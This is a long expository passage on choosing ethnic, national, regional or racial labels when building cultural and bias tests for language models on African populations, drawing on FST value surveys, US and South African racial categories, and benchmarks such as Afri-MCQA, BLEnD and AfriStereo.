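Cluster analysis compares averages, which leaves out how much the people inside each group disagree. The between-group share brings that disagreement in. It is the part of all variation in answers that lies between groups and not between individuals inside them. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, borrowed the measure from population genetics, where it goes by the name of the fixation index, or FST:

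FST = (HT − HS) / HT

HT is the chance that two people drawn at random from the whole population give different answers. HS is the same chance for two people from the same group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), a shorter account of the research, gives the hypothetical example of asking the Amhara and the Oromo, two peoples of Ethiopia, whether children should be obedient. If two-thirds of each people say yes, FST is 0, because knowing which people someone belongs to doesn't help you guess their answer. If every Amhara says yes and every Oromo says no, FST is 1.

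Real answers fall in between. Take two groups of equal size, with 60% saying yes in one and 40% in the other. The population as a whole splits evenly, so two random people disagree half the time and HT is 0.5. Within the first group the chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48, and it is the same in the second. FST is therefore (0.5 − 0.48) / 0.5, which comes to 0.04. Other splits work the same way:

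| Yes in group A | Yes in group B | HS | FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.095 | 0.81 |

When two equal groups average 50%, as here, FST is the square of the gap between them, which makes moderate differences look tiny. A gap of 0.1 gives an FST of 0.01, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.04. At 60% in one group and 40% in the other, which most people would call a clear difference of opinion, 96% of the variation still lies within the groups.

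The last row is close to a real case, the answers about lineage in Tenkorang and Owusu's Ghanaian survey.

### What the surveys show about values

Desmet and colleagues calculated FST for 76 countries from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, using interviews from 1981 to 2008. They first had to decide what counted as an ethnic group. For many African countries, the survey had recorded ethnicity only as "Black" or "White". In Zambia, 99.5% of respondents were "Black", so that label would have hidden nearly all the country's ethnic variety. The researchers instead grouped people by the language they spoke at home, which gave 18 groups in Zambia.

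On average, only 1.2% of the variation in answers lay between the ethnic groups of a country. When the economists grouped people by country instead, the figure was 7.4%. The average share between ethnic groups differed little by subject, at 1.1% for politics and society, 1.4% for religion and morals, and 1.7% for national identity. If a test of opinions can have only one label, the country is usually a better choice than the ethnic group, though more than nine-tenths of the variation is among people who share a country.

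Ethnicity still helps to predict answers. In sub-Saharan Africa it made a statistically significant difference on 62% of the questions, after allowing for age, sex, education and income. Chance alone would produce about 5%. But ethnicity improved prediction only slightly. The other four factors together explained 2.4% of the variation in answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.3%. Naming an ethnic group in a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a member of a stated group, therefore gives the model a real but weak clue. A model that gives every Akan persona the same opinion exaggerates the effect of ethnicity, even if most Akan hold that opinion.

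A single national figure can hide differences between groups, even when those differences make up only a small share of the variance. For two groups of equal size whose average support is 50%, a share of 1% means a gap of 10 percentage points, and a share of 2% means a gap of 14. With a 14-point gap, 57% of one group and 43% of the other might support a proposal. The majority opinion then differs between the groups, and a model that answers "50%" for both will miss that.

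The next table shows gaps of this kind, calculated from the shares for six African countries, alongside the clusters that van Pinxteren found with different data.

| Country | Between-group share of values | Equivalent gap between two equal groups | Peoples and clusters in the 2019 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 2.9% | 17 points | 4 in 4 clusters |
| Burkina Faso | 2.1% | 14 points | 3 in 1 cluster |
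| Uganda | 1.9% | 14 points | 14 in 9 clusters |
| Ghana | 1.6% | 13 points | 5 in 2 clusters |
| Nigeria | 1.0% | 10 points | 6 in 3 clusters |
| Tanzania | 0.4% | 7 points | 14 in 5 clusters |

Burkina Faso and Uganda have almost the same between-group shares, although the cluster analysis makes Burkina Faso look unified and Uganda fragmented. A designer who relied on the clusters alone would give Burkina Faso one label and Uganda nine.

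Tanzania's low share may reflect the survey's categories more than Tanzanians' values. The survey divided Tanzanians into only three groups, and ethnicity made a significant difference on 19% of the questions. Desmet and colleagues also analysed Afrobarometer's 2008 interviews, which recorded 38 Tanzanian groups, and found that ethnicity made a significant difference on 65% of the questions. For Uganda, the share rose from 35% with nine groups to 91% with 26. Afrobarometer also asked different questions, so the categories may not be the only reason for the increases. Still, anyone who finds little variation between groups should check how broad the groups were.

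A low share can also hide a small group with very different views. For example, a people might make up 2% of a country, with 80% of them supporting a proposal that 40% of everyone else supports. The gap is 40 points, yet FST is only 0.013, about the same as the average across the 76 countries. FST weights groups by size, so it is much more informative about the typical citizen than about the smallest peoples.

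Questions with many possible answers also need care, because FST can understate how much groups differ. Desmet and colleagues give an example with four options, a to d. In one society, 90% of the first group choose b and 10% choose a, the second group's percentages are reversed, and FST is 0.64. In another society, the first group splits evenly between a and b, and the second evenly between c and d. The two groups have no answer in common, but FST is only 0.33 because people within each group disagree so much. The economists checked their results against an index without this flaw and found almost the same ranking of countries. For a single question, such as which dish people serve at a wedding, a designer should still look at the answers themselves before trusting FST.

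### Customs can divide peoples whose opinions are close

Nearly all these figures concern opinions and values, so they are poor evidence about customs. For example, the Akan, Ewe, Ga and Dagomba fell into the same cluster in van Pinxteren's analysis. On that basis, a designer could reasonably use one label for all four in a test about government, but it would be badly wrong to use one answer for the Akan and the Ewe in a question about lineage, where the between-group share is around 0.8.

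Customs don't always divide people so sharply, but the little direct evidence suggests larger differences than the value surveys find. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compares 49 cultural traits among 759 people from several ethnolinguistic groups, including the Turkana of northern Kenya. The average FST between pairs of these groups ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, roughly seven to eighteen times the 1.2% that Desmet and colleagues found. The difference is too large to ignore, even though the figures are not strictly comparable, since one set comes from selected pairs of peoples and the other from all the recorded groups in a country.

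The researchers also compared smaller units. FST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people and between territorial sections of the Turkana. Even the most distinct pair of clans or sections was more alike than the most similar pair of peoples. For most of those 49 traits, a label for the whole people would probably serve well. That can't be assumed everywhere, because Ohafia and its patrilineal neighbours share a single ethnic name but have opposite rules about land.

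### When an ethnic difference is really a regional one

People who share an ethnic identity often live near each other, so a difference between two peoples may reflect where they live. In *Ethnicity and Climate Dissensus in Africa*, Caughey, Johnston and Lieberman (2025) examined this using eight questions about climate change from Afrobarometer surveys in 29 countries. In about half of the countries, ethnic groups disagreed at least moderately on one or more questions. They disagreed more about the changes they had noticed in the climate than about how anyone should respond.

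Differences in education, income or occupation did not account for this, but geography explained much more of it. Ethnic groups disagreed much more across regions than within them, and most in countries where they lived furthest apart. For example, a group in a dry north and a group in a wet south may answer questions about drought differently simply because they have had different weather.

Earlier research loosely fits this pattern. Caughey and colleagues cite a study in urban Kampala that found no distinct ethnic preferences about public services, and another across 18 countries that found ethnic differences over policy. The results may differ because people from many groups in a city use the same roads and clinics, whereas a national sample also includes differences between places. However, the two studies asked about different policies, which may also explain the difference.

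A similar problem affects any pilot that interviews the Akan in one town and the Ewe in another. If their answers differ, nobody can tell whether to label the difference by ethnicity or by place. The designer needs to interview each group in at least two areas, and preferably find one area where both live. Ethnicity may still matter among people who share an area. Caughey and colleagues also mention focus groups in Benin, where members of different ethnic groups in the same climate zone had noticed much the same changes in the weather but coped with them differently. A question about the weather there could use a regional label, but a question about how farmers respond would also need an ethnic one.

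### A rule for choosing the level

The rule for the Ohafia villages is to stop dividing where a further split no longer changes the answers that matter. It also works for countries and peoples if the designer applies it to one question at a time. How large a change must be to matter depends on whether the question is about knowledge or values.

For a knowledge question, the label is too broad if an answer that is right for one group would be wrong for another. The between-group share is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the answer key would have to change. If 95% of one people and 80% of another name the father's line, the same key works for both, though the test should not treat the minority's answer as ignorance. If most of the second people name the mother's line, that group needs its own question and key.

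For a question about values, the designer has to decide how large an error is acceptable. After checking that the gap between two groups is too large to be chance, it is reasonable to start splitting them at ten points. If the groups are the same size, a ten-point gap puts their combined figure five points off for each. But if one group makes up 90% of the total, the combined figure is only one point off for that group and nine points off for the minority. A designer who cares about minorities should therefore look at the error for each group as well as the gap.

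Existing evidence can suggest where to begin:

| Question | Evidence | Label to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Should women be able to lead as men do? | Groups cluster by country on gender attitudes | Country |
| Is the president doing a good job? | Answers may depend on whose leader is in power | People, with the date of the survey |
| Have droughts become worse? | Ethnic groups disagree more across regions than within them | Region |
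| Whose lineage does a child join in Ghana? | Akan and Ewe give opposite answers | People |
| Who inherits farmland among the Igbo? | Ohafia and Afikpo differ from most Igbo communities | Locality |

These labels are only starting points. Before settling on one, the designer should run a pilot that also tests one level finer and one level broader. For women's leadership in Ghana, the pilot would compare the Akan, Ewe and Dagomba, and then Ghana with Togo. If the three peoples differ by four points, the country label can stay. If the Dagomba differ from the other two by twenty points, they need a separate figure on that question, though perhaps not on others.

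Checking whether a broader label would work can save effort. For example, the Acholi, Lango and Luo might need only one label for some questions, despite the border between Uganda and Kenya.

How people identify themselves is a separate matter, and it matters more for the wording of persona prompts. In Afrobarometer's *Africans struggle with interethnic trust but embrace coexistence* (2025), which covers 33 countries, 41% of respondents felt more attached to their nation than to their ethnic group, 14% felt the reverse, and 45% felt both equally. A prompt that mentions only ethnic group therefore uses an identity that few people put first. "A Ghanaian Ewe woman from Ho" is closer to how most people see themselves than "an Ewe". But someone can feel Ghanaian first and still belong to their father's lineage, so the answer key for a question about lineage should follow custom, regardless of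 how the respondent identifies.

These studies have no figures for many small peoples, such as the Jonam, and the threshold of 100 respondents excluded many more groups in 2021. Members of these groups may think differently from their neighbours, so a test's label should not include them until someone has interviewed them. Otherwise, readers may assume that a score for "Uganda" or "the Alur" covers people whose answers nobody has collected.

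## When "Black" is a usable label and when it is not

In Zambia, "Black" covers nearly everyone, so it barely helps tell groups apart. In the United States, the same word separates people whom police officers, employers and landlords have often treated differently. A test designer therefore needs to know where people use the label, and for what purpose, before judging it.

### Who counts as Black in the United States and South Africa

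The US government defines "Black or African American" broadly. According to the Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation*, the category covers people with "origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa". Its examples are African American, Jamaican, Haitian, Nigerian, Ethiopian and Somali. Egyptians belong to a different category, "Middle Eastern or North African", so even in US statistics "African" and "Black" don't mean the same thing. The definition is also circular, since it uses the word "Black" to explain who is Black.

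The federal categories date from 1977, when officials wanted consistent data largely to enforce civil rights laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes how the rules for classifying people have changed. The 1977 rule put someone of mixed ancestry in the category that best matched how their community saw them. Since 1997, agencies have preferred to let people classify themselves. The two rules can put the same person in different groups. For example, a Ghanaian accountant in Virginia may call herself only Ghanaian, while her employer and the local police think of her as Black.

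A 2024 revision requires agencies to collect more detailed categories by default and gives them until March 2029 to comply. Researchers could then study Nigerian Americans separately or count them with all Black Americans, depending on the question. But the census itself may stop asking about race. Wang (2026) reports this in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, which covers a proposed rule that the Census Bureau released on 9 September 2026. The Census Project also describes the rule in *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026).

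South African employment law defines "black" more broadly than the census does. Under the Employment Equity Act of 1998, "black people" means Africans, Coloureds and Indians. "Coloured" is the usual South African term for people of mixed African, Asian and European ancestry. These groups go back to apartheid, when the state assigned everyone a race that determined where they could live and whom they could marry. The census uses the category "Black African" and counts Coloured and Indian people separately. A South African of Indian descent is therefore black in employment law but not in the census, and would probably tick "Asian" on an American form. A score for "Black South Africans" means little unless the test's designer explains which definition applies.

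### How African immigrants describe themselves

Some Africans first encounter "Black" as a personal identity when they move abroad. Alao (2023), in *Diasporic Consciousness in African Immigrants’ Support for #BlackLivesMatter*, interviewed 28 African immigrants and children of immigrants in the United States, most of them with ties to West Africa. One of them, Farah, who had left Nigeria at fourteen, remembered being angry that a college entrance exam form offered "Black" or "African American" but not "African". "When you're in Africa, you don't think you're Black," she said. Where nearly everyone is Black, names that distinguish nationality, language or home town are more useful. However, Farah was recalling Nigeria after leaving it, so her account is only indirect evidence about people who stayed.

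Alao began by asking participants whether they identified as "Black", "African American" or "African". Twenty-two chose "African", three of them together with another label. Five chose "African American" and one chose "Black". When the conversation later turned to racism and the police, all 28 came to acknowledge that Americans saw them as Black whatever they called themselves. Eighteen described experiencing racist hostility, including a Ghanaian man who said a police officer had attacked and wrongfully arrested him. Ben, the son of Nigerian immigrants, said "nobody can tell if you're Ghanaian, Nigerian, or from Mississippi". Even Farah said she no longer separated herself from African Americans on matters of discrimination.

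This solidarity had limits. Six participants supported Black Lives Matter but also played down American racism or blamed some of its victims. One Nigerian man thought that Africans stayed out of trouble because they respected the law. The group shared an experience of how others treated them, without necessarily sharing a name for themselves or a view of African Americans.

In *Bound by Blackness*, Abedi-Anim (2017) got nearly the opposite answer about labels from 38 Ethiopian and Nigerian immigrants and their children around Seattle. All of them gave their race as Black or a variation such as African. But Abedi-Anim recorded race and ethnicity separately, so a participant could be "Black" in one column and "Ethiopian" or "Oromo" in the next, while Alao's participants started with a single list that mixed the two. That difference may explain much of the disagreement.

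Both samples were small and well educated, and both researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. They also worked at times of protest. Abedi-Anim started shortly after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014, and Alao about a year after the murder of George Floyd. People might express less solidarity in a year with fewer protests.

The Seattle participants felt what the political scientist Michael Dawson calls linked fate, the belief that your own prospects depend on how your whole group does. The seventeen African Americans whom Abedi-Anim also interviewed felt this about African immigrants. Immigrants' children moved easily between Ethiopian or Nigerian circles and African American ones, for instance by joining Black student unions. Abedi-Anim expects later generations to merge into the wider Black American population, and "Black" would then describe them better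 than it describes some of the immigrants they descend from.

Some African immigrants don't fully identify as Black even after decades in the United States. In Africa Is a Country's *"Black African" may be oxymoronic*, the American child of two Ghanaians asks their parents how they identify. The parents, who had spent more than seventy years in the country between them, answered that they were Ghanaians, Africans and by now African Americans, but not really Black. The writer then held pilot interviews with other Ghanaians who had arrived around Washington between 1960 and 1990. One man called himself completely Black, while another participant accepted the word only as something Americans imposed.

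The Ghanaian parents accepted "African American" and rejected "Black", but many of Abedi-Anim's participants called themselves Black and saw African Americans as a separate ethnic group. Swapping one term for the other in a persona prompt may therefore change who it describes.

Some immigrants welcome the racial label more than the national one. For *I'm Not Habesha, I'm Oromo*, Guluma (2023) interviewed thirty immigrants from Ethiopia's largest ethnic group, the Oromo, in Washington and Minneapolis, which the sociology magazine Contexts describes as cities with large Oromo communities. "Habesha" is a name that many Amhara and Tigrayans use for the shared culture of the Ethiopian and Eritrean highlands. The participants distinguished sharply between being Oromo and being Ethiopian but embraced being Black. According to the University of Maryland, one of them described the Oromo and Black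 identities as "weaving into each other". Guluma's dissertation, *Ethnic identity and homeland politics in the Oromo diaspora*, adds that participants connected Blackness with the subjugation of the Oromo in Ethiopia as well as with racism in America.

A narrower label can be further from how people see themselves. For Guluma's participants, "Ethiopian" would be a worse fit than "Black." Kebede, by contrast, describes second-generation Ethiopian Americans who are Habesha by ethnicity and Black by racial classification, and rejects the idea that being Black means becoming African American.

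People's reasons for choosing a label also seem to matter. Iheoma, Scott and Salter (2025), in *Geopolitical Roots and Branches*, surveyed 451 people of African descent in the United States about which label they preferred and why. Some gave geopolitical reasons, while others gave external reasons or said the label seemed accurate. Choosing for geopolitical reasons consistently predicted how people saw their own race and ancestry, how they perceived American racism and how they engaged in political activism. The survey can't establish whether the label influences the politics or the reverse. Either way, an advertisement for "Black" participants might attract people with somewhat different opinions from one for "African American" participants, and a value test would then compare models with different human answers.

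A survey can avoid most of these problems by asking about race and ethnicity in separate questions and accepting several answers to each. It should also record where people grew up, because someone who has lived in Houston since infancy and someone who lived in Lagos until the age of forty may both write "Black, Nigerian".

### How tests merge Black Americans with Africans

In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) built a test of social bias from Reddit comments. For race, they compared two lists of terms and called the comparison "(African, American)". The first list included "black people", "africans" and "african americans", and the second included "white people", "americans" and "caucasians".

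The researchers searched Reddit for comments that joined a term from the first list to a stereotype such as "violent" or "uncivilized", and annotators marked the biased ones. They then replaced the term with one from the second list and compared the probabilities the language model gave the two versions. They tested DialoGPT, a chatbot model released in 2020, and found significant bias in two of the five comparisons they made across race, religion, gender and sexual orientation. They emphasised the finding on religion.

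The race lists contrast African Americans with Americans, although African Americans are Americans. They also mix prejudice against Africans with prejudice against African Americans. If a model makes "africans are uncivilized" more probable than "americans are uncivilized", it may have learned a colonial stereotype about a continent. If it makes "african americans are violent" more probable than "white people are violent", American crime reporting is a likelier source. A developer would need different training data to correct each problem, but can't tell from a single race score which one the model has. A model with a strong bias against African Americans and an equally strong bias in favour of Africans would look neutral on average.

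More recent work can avoid mixing Africans with African Americans and still use a label that is too broad. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, sorted first names into five groups: "Arab/Middle Eastern", "Asian", "Black", "Hispanic" and "White". Africans have no category of their own. The names came from voter registration records in six Southern US states, and Törnberg used software to choose those most closely associated with each group by comparing them with phrases such as "Black American community". "Black" here means something close to "Black American", but a reader who saw only the one-word label might apply the results to an Igbo man called Chukwuemeka or an Ethiopian woman called Tigist. Törnberg warns against this kind of inference because such categories compress a great deal of variety. Other current tests may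 define their groups differently.

The same risk arises with preference datasets, in which people choose the better of two model answers and developers train models on their choices. Suppose a developer recruits 100 Black Americans at random and describes the resulting dataset as including African perspectives. Abedi-Anim cites an estimate from 2015 that immigrants made up nearly 9% of the US Black population. At that rate, the sample would include about nine immigrants, some of them from the Caribbean. The African immigrants might include two Nigerians and one Ethiopian, or no Ethiopians. The dataset could still be a good record of Black Americans' preferences, provided it is labeled as one.

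### Why a South African cluster is weak evidence about race

Given the history of apartheid, a designer might expect opinions in South Africa to divide along racial lines. They didn't in van Pinxteren's cluster analysis of Afrobarometer answers from 2014 and 2015. The thirteen South African groups fell into three subclusters:

| Subcluster | South African groups |
|---|---|
| 12b | Xhosa, Sotho, Tswana, Swazi, Venda, Shangaan, White Afrikaans speakers, White English speakers |
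| 12d | Zulu |
| 7a | Pedi, Coloured Afrikaans speakers, Coloured English speakers, Indian |

Black groups appear in all three rows, and most of them share a subcluster with both White groups. White and Coloured Afrikaans speakers are also in different rows, even though they share a home language. On this evidence, "Black" would be a poor label for summarizing what South Africans think about their government. It would combine the Xhosa with the Pedi, although the analysis put the Xhosa closer to White South Africans than to the Pedi.

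Most of the questions were about government, and none were about marriage, ancestors or inheritance, so the answers don't show that the Xhosa and White South Africans have much the same culture. There were also no questions about land reform or racial preferences in hiring, where apartheid left Black and White families with very different interests. The position of the Zulu may also be partly political, like that of the Kikuyu in Kenya, because South Africa's president at the time, Jacob Zuma, was Zulu.

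Such groupings are also hard to interpret because the method relies on correlation, which depends on the shape of a pattern and ignores its size. Van Pinxteren expressed each group's answer to a question as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all groups, then calculated how strongly the groups' patterns correlated. If one group scores (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) on three questions and another scores (1, 2, −3), their correlation is 1, so the method treats them as identical, even though the first is close to average on every question and the second is far from it. Two groups that score (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) nearly agree, but their correlation is −1, which puts them as far apart as possible.

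The larger clusters also join distant peoples, as with the Igbo and the Bemba. The subcluster with the Pedi, Coloured and Indian groups belongs to a larger cluster whose only other member is Tunisia. The Zulu, Xhosa and White groups are in a larger cluster with the Lozi and Nyanja of Zambia.

Van Pinxteren's analysis couldn't compare race directly with ethnicity, because it separated White and Coloured respondents by race and language but divided Black respondents by ethnicity and never combined them into a single group. A designer who wants to know whether race matters should compare the answers to each question by race and then by ethnicity. On land reform, for example, the designer could compare all Black Africans with all White respondents, and then the Xhosa, Zulu and Pedi with each other. If the racial gap is large and the three peoples answer alike, "Black African" is a good label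 for that question.

### Where the racial label is the right one

A test of discrimination should group people by how the person discriminating sees them, even though some of them would choose another name for themselves. An employer who rejects an applicant for seeming Black is unlikely to ask first whether the applicant's family comes from Ghana or the United States. This grouping may not be enough for African immigrants, because Abedi-Anim's participants described discrimination over accent and religion as well as race. A test could therefore compare a Nigerian applicant with both an African American applicant and a White one.

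Törnberg's study measures discrimination of this kind. Besides the experiment with names, it includes 35 short texts, each written with the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Many African Americans speak this second variety, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, "she be working" describes something she does regularly. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the texts and their writers. The gap is the percentage of "yes" answers for the African American version minus the percentage for the standard one.

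| Judgement | Average gap, in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

When only the name changed, however, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected when training models to avoid the best-known form of hiring bias. Someone who tested only names could conclude that Black applicants had a small advantage and miss the penalty for dialect. Even within the United States, then, a result for "Black" is incomplete without the cue used in the test, such as a name or dialect.

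The dialect experiment compared African American Vernacular English only with the standard variety, so part of the gap in professional tone could be a penalty for any informal or regional English. Adding a third version in another dialect, such as Appalachian English, would help to separate that general penalty from one specific to African American Vernacular English. The distinction would matter to a developer trying to fix the model, though it makes little difference to an applicant who loses a job.

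Törnberg's models judged American writing, and none of the questions concerned a Yoruba naming ceremony or the proper way to greet an elder in Amharic. The results are therefore not evidence about a model's competence in Lagos or Addis Ababa. A model could rate both American varieties equally and fail every question about life in those cities, or answer those questions well and still mark down African American writers. Fixing the dialect penalty would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't be evidence of progress on African cultures.

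The size of the penalty doesn't carry over either. People in Lagos use Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba and many other languages, and a model may treat these quite differently from African American Vernacular English. To test for discrimination there, a designer should first ask people in Lagos which signals employers react to. Depending on the answers, the designer might compare standard Nigerian English with Pidgin, or Igbo names with Yoruba ones. In Addis Ababa, the designer might compare Oromo names with Amhara ones. The label "Black" would be useless in any of these comparisons because it describes the people on both sides.

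### Matching the label to the purpose

The table below is a starting point for common kinds of test. The permitted claims are narrow because each result depends on the people, cues and questions the designer chose.

| Purpose of the test | Label to use | Claim the result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Find racial discrimination in US hiring | "Black", with names and dialect tested separately | How the model treats these American cues in this hiring task |
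| Find discrimination against African immigrants in the US | "Black" together with nationality, accent or religion | Whether, say, Nigerian applicants fare differently from African American and White ones |
| Compare a model with the opinions of Black Americans | "Black", as respondents describe themselves, with their birthplace recorded | How closely the model matches the people surveyed in the US |
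| Find racial discrimination in South African hiring | "Black African", "Coloured", "Indian" and "White", each scored separately | How the model treats each group in this hiring task |
| Compare a model with South Africans' views of their government | Country and ethnolinguistic group, with race as a further check | How closely the model matches those groups at the date of the survey |
| Find ethnic discrimination in Addis Ababa | The names people use there, such as "Oromo" and "Amhara" | How the model treats these groups in the situation tested |
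| Test knowledge of customs in Lagos | People and locality, such as "Yoruba families in Lagos" | Whether the model knows the customs of the community that supplied the answers |

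## Whose knowledge the existing African benchmarks cover

A benchmark can support a claim about Yoruba families in Lagos only if Yoruba families in Lagos supplied the answers. Benchmarks are rarely published with that much detail about their sources. Four of them contain questions about African societies, and each has a label that covers communities the researchers never asked.

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers the most African languages and countries. The original version has about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about photographs from 12 countries, in 15 African languages and English. It has since grown to roughly 8,000 pairs, 16 languages and 13 countries, according to *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the project. The scores below come from the 15-language version.

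*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares everyday life in 16 countries and regions, three of them African: Algeria, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria. *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) contains stereotypes gathered from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. The fourth test, AfriNORM, has 65 questions, all about the Yoruba.

| Test | Who supplied the material | Label on the result | Differences it can reveal inside the label |
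|---|---|---|---|
| Afri-MCQA | Freelancers living where people speak the language | Language and country | Some, between Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba questions or Amharic and Oromo ones |
| BLEnD, Northern Nigeria | Five Hausa speakers | Region | None between peoples or towns |
| AfriStereo | 107 online volunteers, mostly urban | "African", with ethnic groups named in some items | Which groups attract which stereotypes, but not what the groups do |
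| AfriNORM | Local experts | "African cultures" | None, because all the questions are about one people |

### Who answered the questions

Tonja and colleagues hired their question writers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Applicants had to be fluent in English, have experience of similar work and live in a country where people speak the language they would cover. The published list of writers has one entry per language, with the person's gender, age group and residence in Africa. The writer listed for Twi, a variety of Akan, is a woman between 18 and 30. The list doesn't show which town she knows or which dialect she grew up with.

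A coordinator, also a native speaker, then checked every item. Coordinators and writers discussed any disagreements, and the project team settled those that remained. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it means that the questions for a language such as Hausa, which has an estimated 77 million speakers, draw on the knowledge of very few people. If the writer and the coordinator came from towns with different customs, their discussion would remove that difference from the questions.

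For many of the questions this hardly matters. One asks which Ugandan company makes the snacks in a photograph, and any regular shopper in Kampala could probably answer it. The picture categories include brands, public figures and landmarks, which people across a country share. A score labelled "Luganda" therefore partly measures knowledge of Uganda as a whole, and a high score is weak evidence that a model knows the wedding customs of the Baganda, whose language is Luganda.

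Afri-MCQA's choice of languages also limits what it can test. Its only questions from Ghana are in Twi, so it can't test whether a model confuses the Akan with the Ewe. Its Sesotho questions come from Lesotho, although millions of people in South Africa also speak the language. Van Pinxteren's value scores for the two populations were far apart.

Myung and colleagues put each question to more people: five native speakers, nearly all of whom had spent more than half their lives in the place concerned. For Northern Nigeria, the researchers couldn't find enough people through a crowdsourcing site, so they recruited five Hausa speakers directly. They warn that the people who answered for a country sometimes came from the same locality. If all five lived in Kano, a unanimous answer would be good evidence about Kano but weaker evidence about Sokoto. The label "Northern Nigeria" also covers the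 Kanuri, the Nupe and many other peoples, whose customs may differ from those of Hausa families.

Le Beux and colleagues reached more people, but they recruited unpaid volunteers through LinkedIn, Instagram, X and personal contacts, and most of these volunteers lived in cities. By the published percentages, about 73 were from Nigeria, 21 from Kenya and 12 from Senegal. Most of the "African" stereotypes in this collection were therefore reported by well-connected Nigerians.

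The meaning of a stereotype also depends on the speaker's own group. One statement in the collection is that Yoruba people are loud, which means something different from a Yoruba comedian than from an Igbo landlord. The published breakdown of respondents by country, age and gender isn't enough to show which group a speaker belongs to.

Of the four benchmarks, AfriNORM gives the least information about its contributors. Gali and colleagues credit local experts with the scenarios but don't give their number or their home towns. The Yoruba city-states have separate histories, so a reader might want to know whether the rules come from Ibadan, Ekiti or Lagos.

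### What the scores by language can show

The researchers asked each Afri-MCQA question both with four answer options and without any. They tested seven models on written questions and five of those models on recorded speech. The table gives average percentages of correct answers. An open model is one that anyone can download.

| Format | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the African language | Best open model, in English | Best open model, in the African language |
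|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, four options | 79 | 76 | 59 | 44 |
| Written, no options | 38 | 38 | 24 | 7 |
| Spoken, four options | 82 | 73 | 52 | 30 |

Gemini, a Google model, did much better with four options than without, and guessing can't account for all of the gain. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that could answer 38% of the questions without options and guessed the rest would score about 54%, well short of Gemini's 79%. Gemini must often have identified a correct answer it couldn't produce, or ruled out the wrong ones. People who ask a chatbot about a custom don't usually supply four options, so the 38% score is closer to what they would experience.

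The open models had trouble with the languages themselves. On recordings, Gemini identified the language 96% of the time, while two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, managed 2% and 4%. Tonja and colleagues also gave the models a general-knowledge test that has little to do with African customs. The larger Qwen fell from 74% in English to 36% in African languages on that test, a bigger drop than on the cultural questions. A low score on questions in Igbo may therefore reflect poor Igbo, and isn't by itself evidence that a model has flattened the Igbo into their neighbours. For that, the English versions are more useful:

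| Written questions in English, four options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Nigeria | 81 | 62 | 55 |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 83 | 55 | 49 |
| Igbo, Nigeria | 80 | 50 | 41 |
| Amharic, Ethiopia | 76 | 50 | 43 |
| Oromo, Ethiopia | 76 | 54 | 46 |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | 88 | 58 | 47 |
| Chichewa, Malawi | 66 | 47 | 42 |
| Sesotho, Lesotho | 88 | 75 | 70 |

A single "Nigeria" score for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would be about 56%, hiding a gap of more than 12 points between the Hausa and Igbo questions. The same label would hide little for Gemini, whose three Nigerian scores are within about three points of each other. How much a broad label hides can depend on the model as well as on the peoples it covers.

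Each language has its own photographs and questions, so Gemma may have scored higher on Hausa than on Igbo because the Hausa set is easier, rather than because it learned more about the Hausa. The Sesotho results suggest that difficulty varies a lot. Qwen 2.5 3B, a very small model, got 70% of the Sesotho questions right in English, and it is unlikely to have learned more about Lesotho than about the Igbo. The wrong options in the Sesotho set may have been easier to rule out.

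The prompts used for these scores also named only the country, so a model was given the word "Nigeria" with Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba questions alike and had to infer which people each question was about from the photograph or the wording. Naming the country made almost no difference to Gemini's average in English, but adding "South Africa" to the Zulu questions lowered its score from 89% to 67% in English and raised it from 40% to 62% in Zulu. Until someone explains why the effect reversed, the Zulu figures are poor evidence for any conclusion. A useful follow-up would run the same questions twice, first naming only the country and then naming the people as well.

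None of these three papers reports results for the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model that Tonja and colleagues tested, GPT-5 was the strongest in the AfriNORM study, and BLEnD's published results stop at GPT-4. Newer models may well score higher, but the questions would still come from the same few people.

### Questions written for somewhere else

Comparing communities fairly requires asking them the same questions, so BLEnD uses templates. At least two people from each country wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, including food, family and holidays. Myung and colleagues removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one place, which left 500. They then replaced "your country" with the name of each country or region and asked local annotators the resulting questions.

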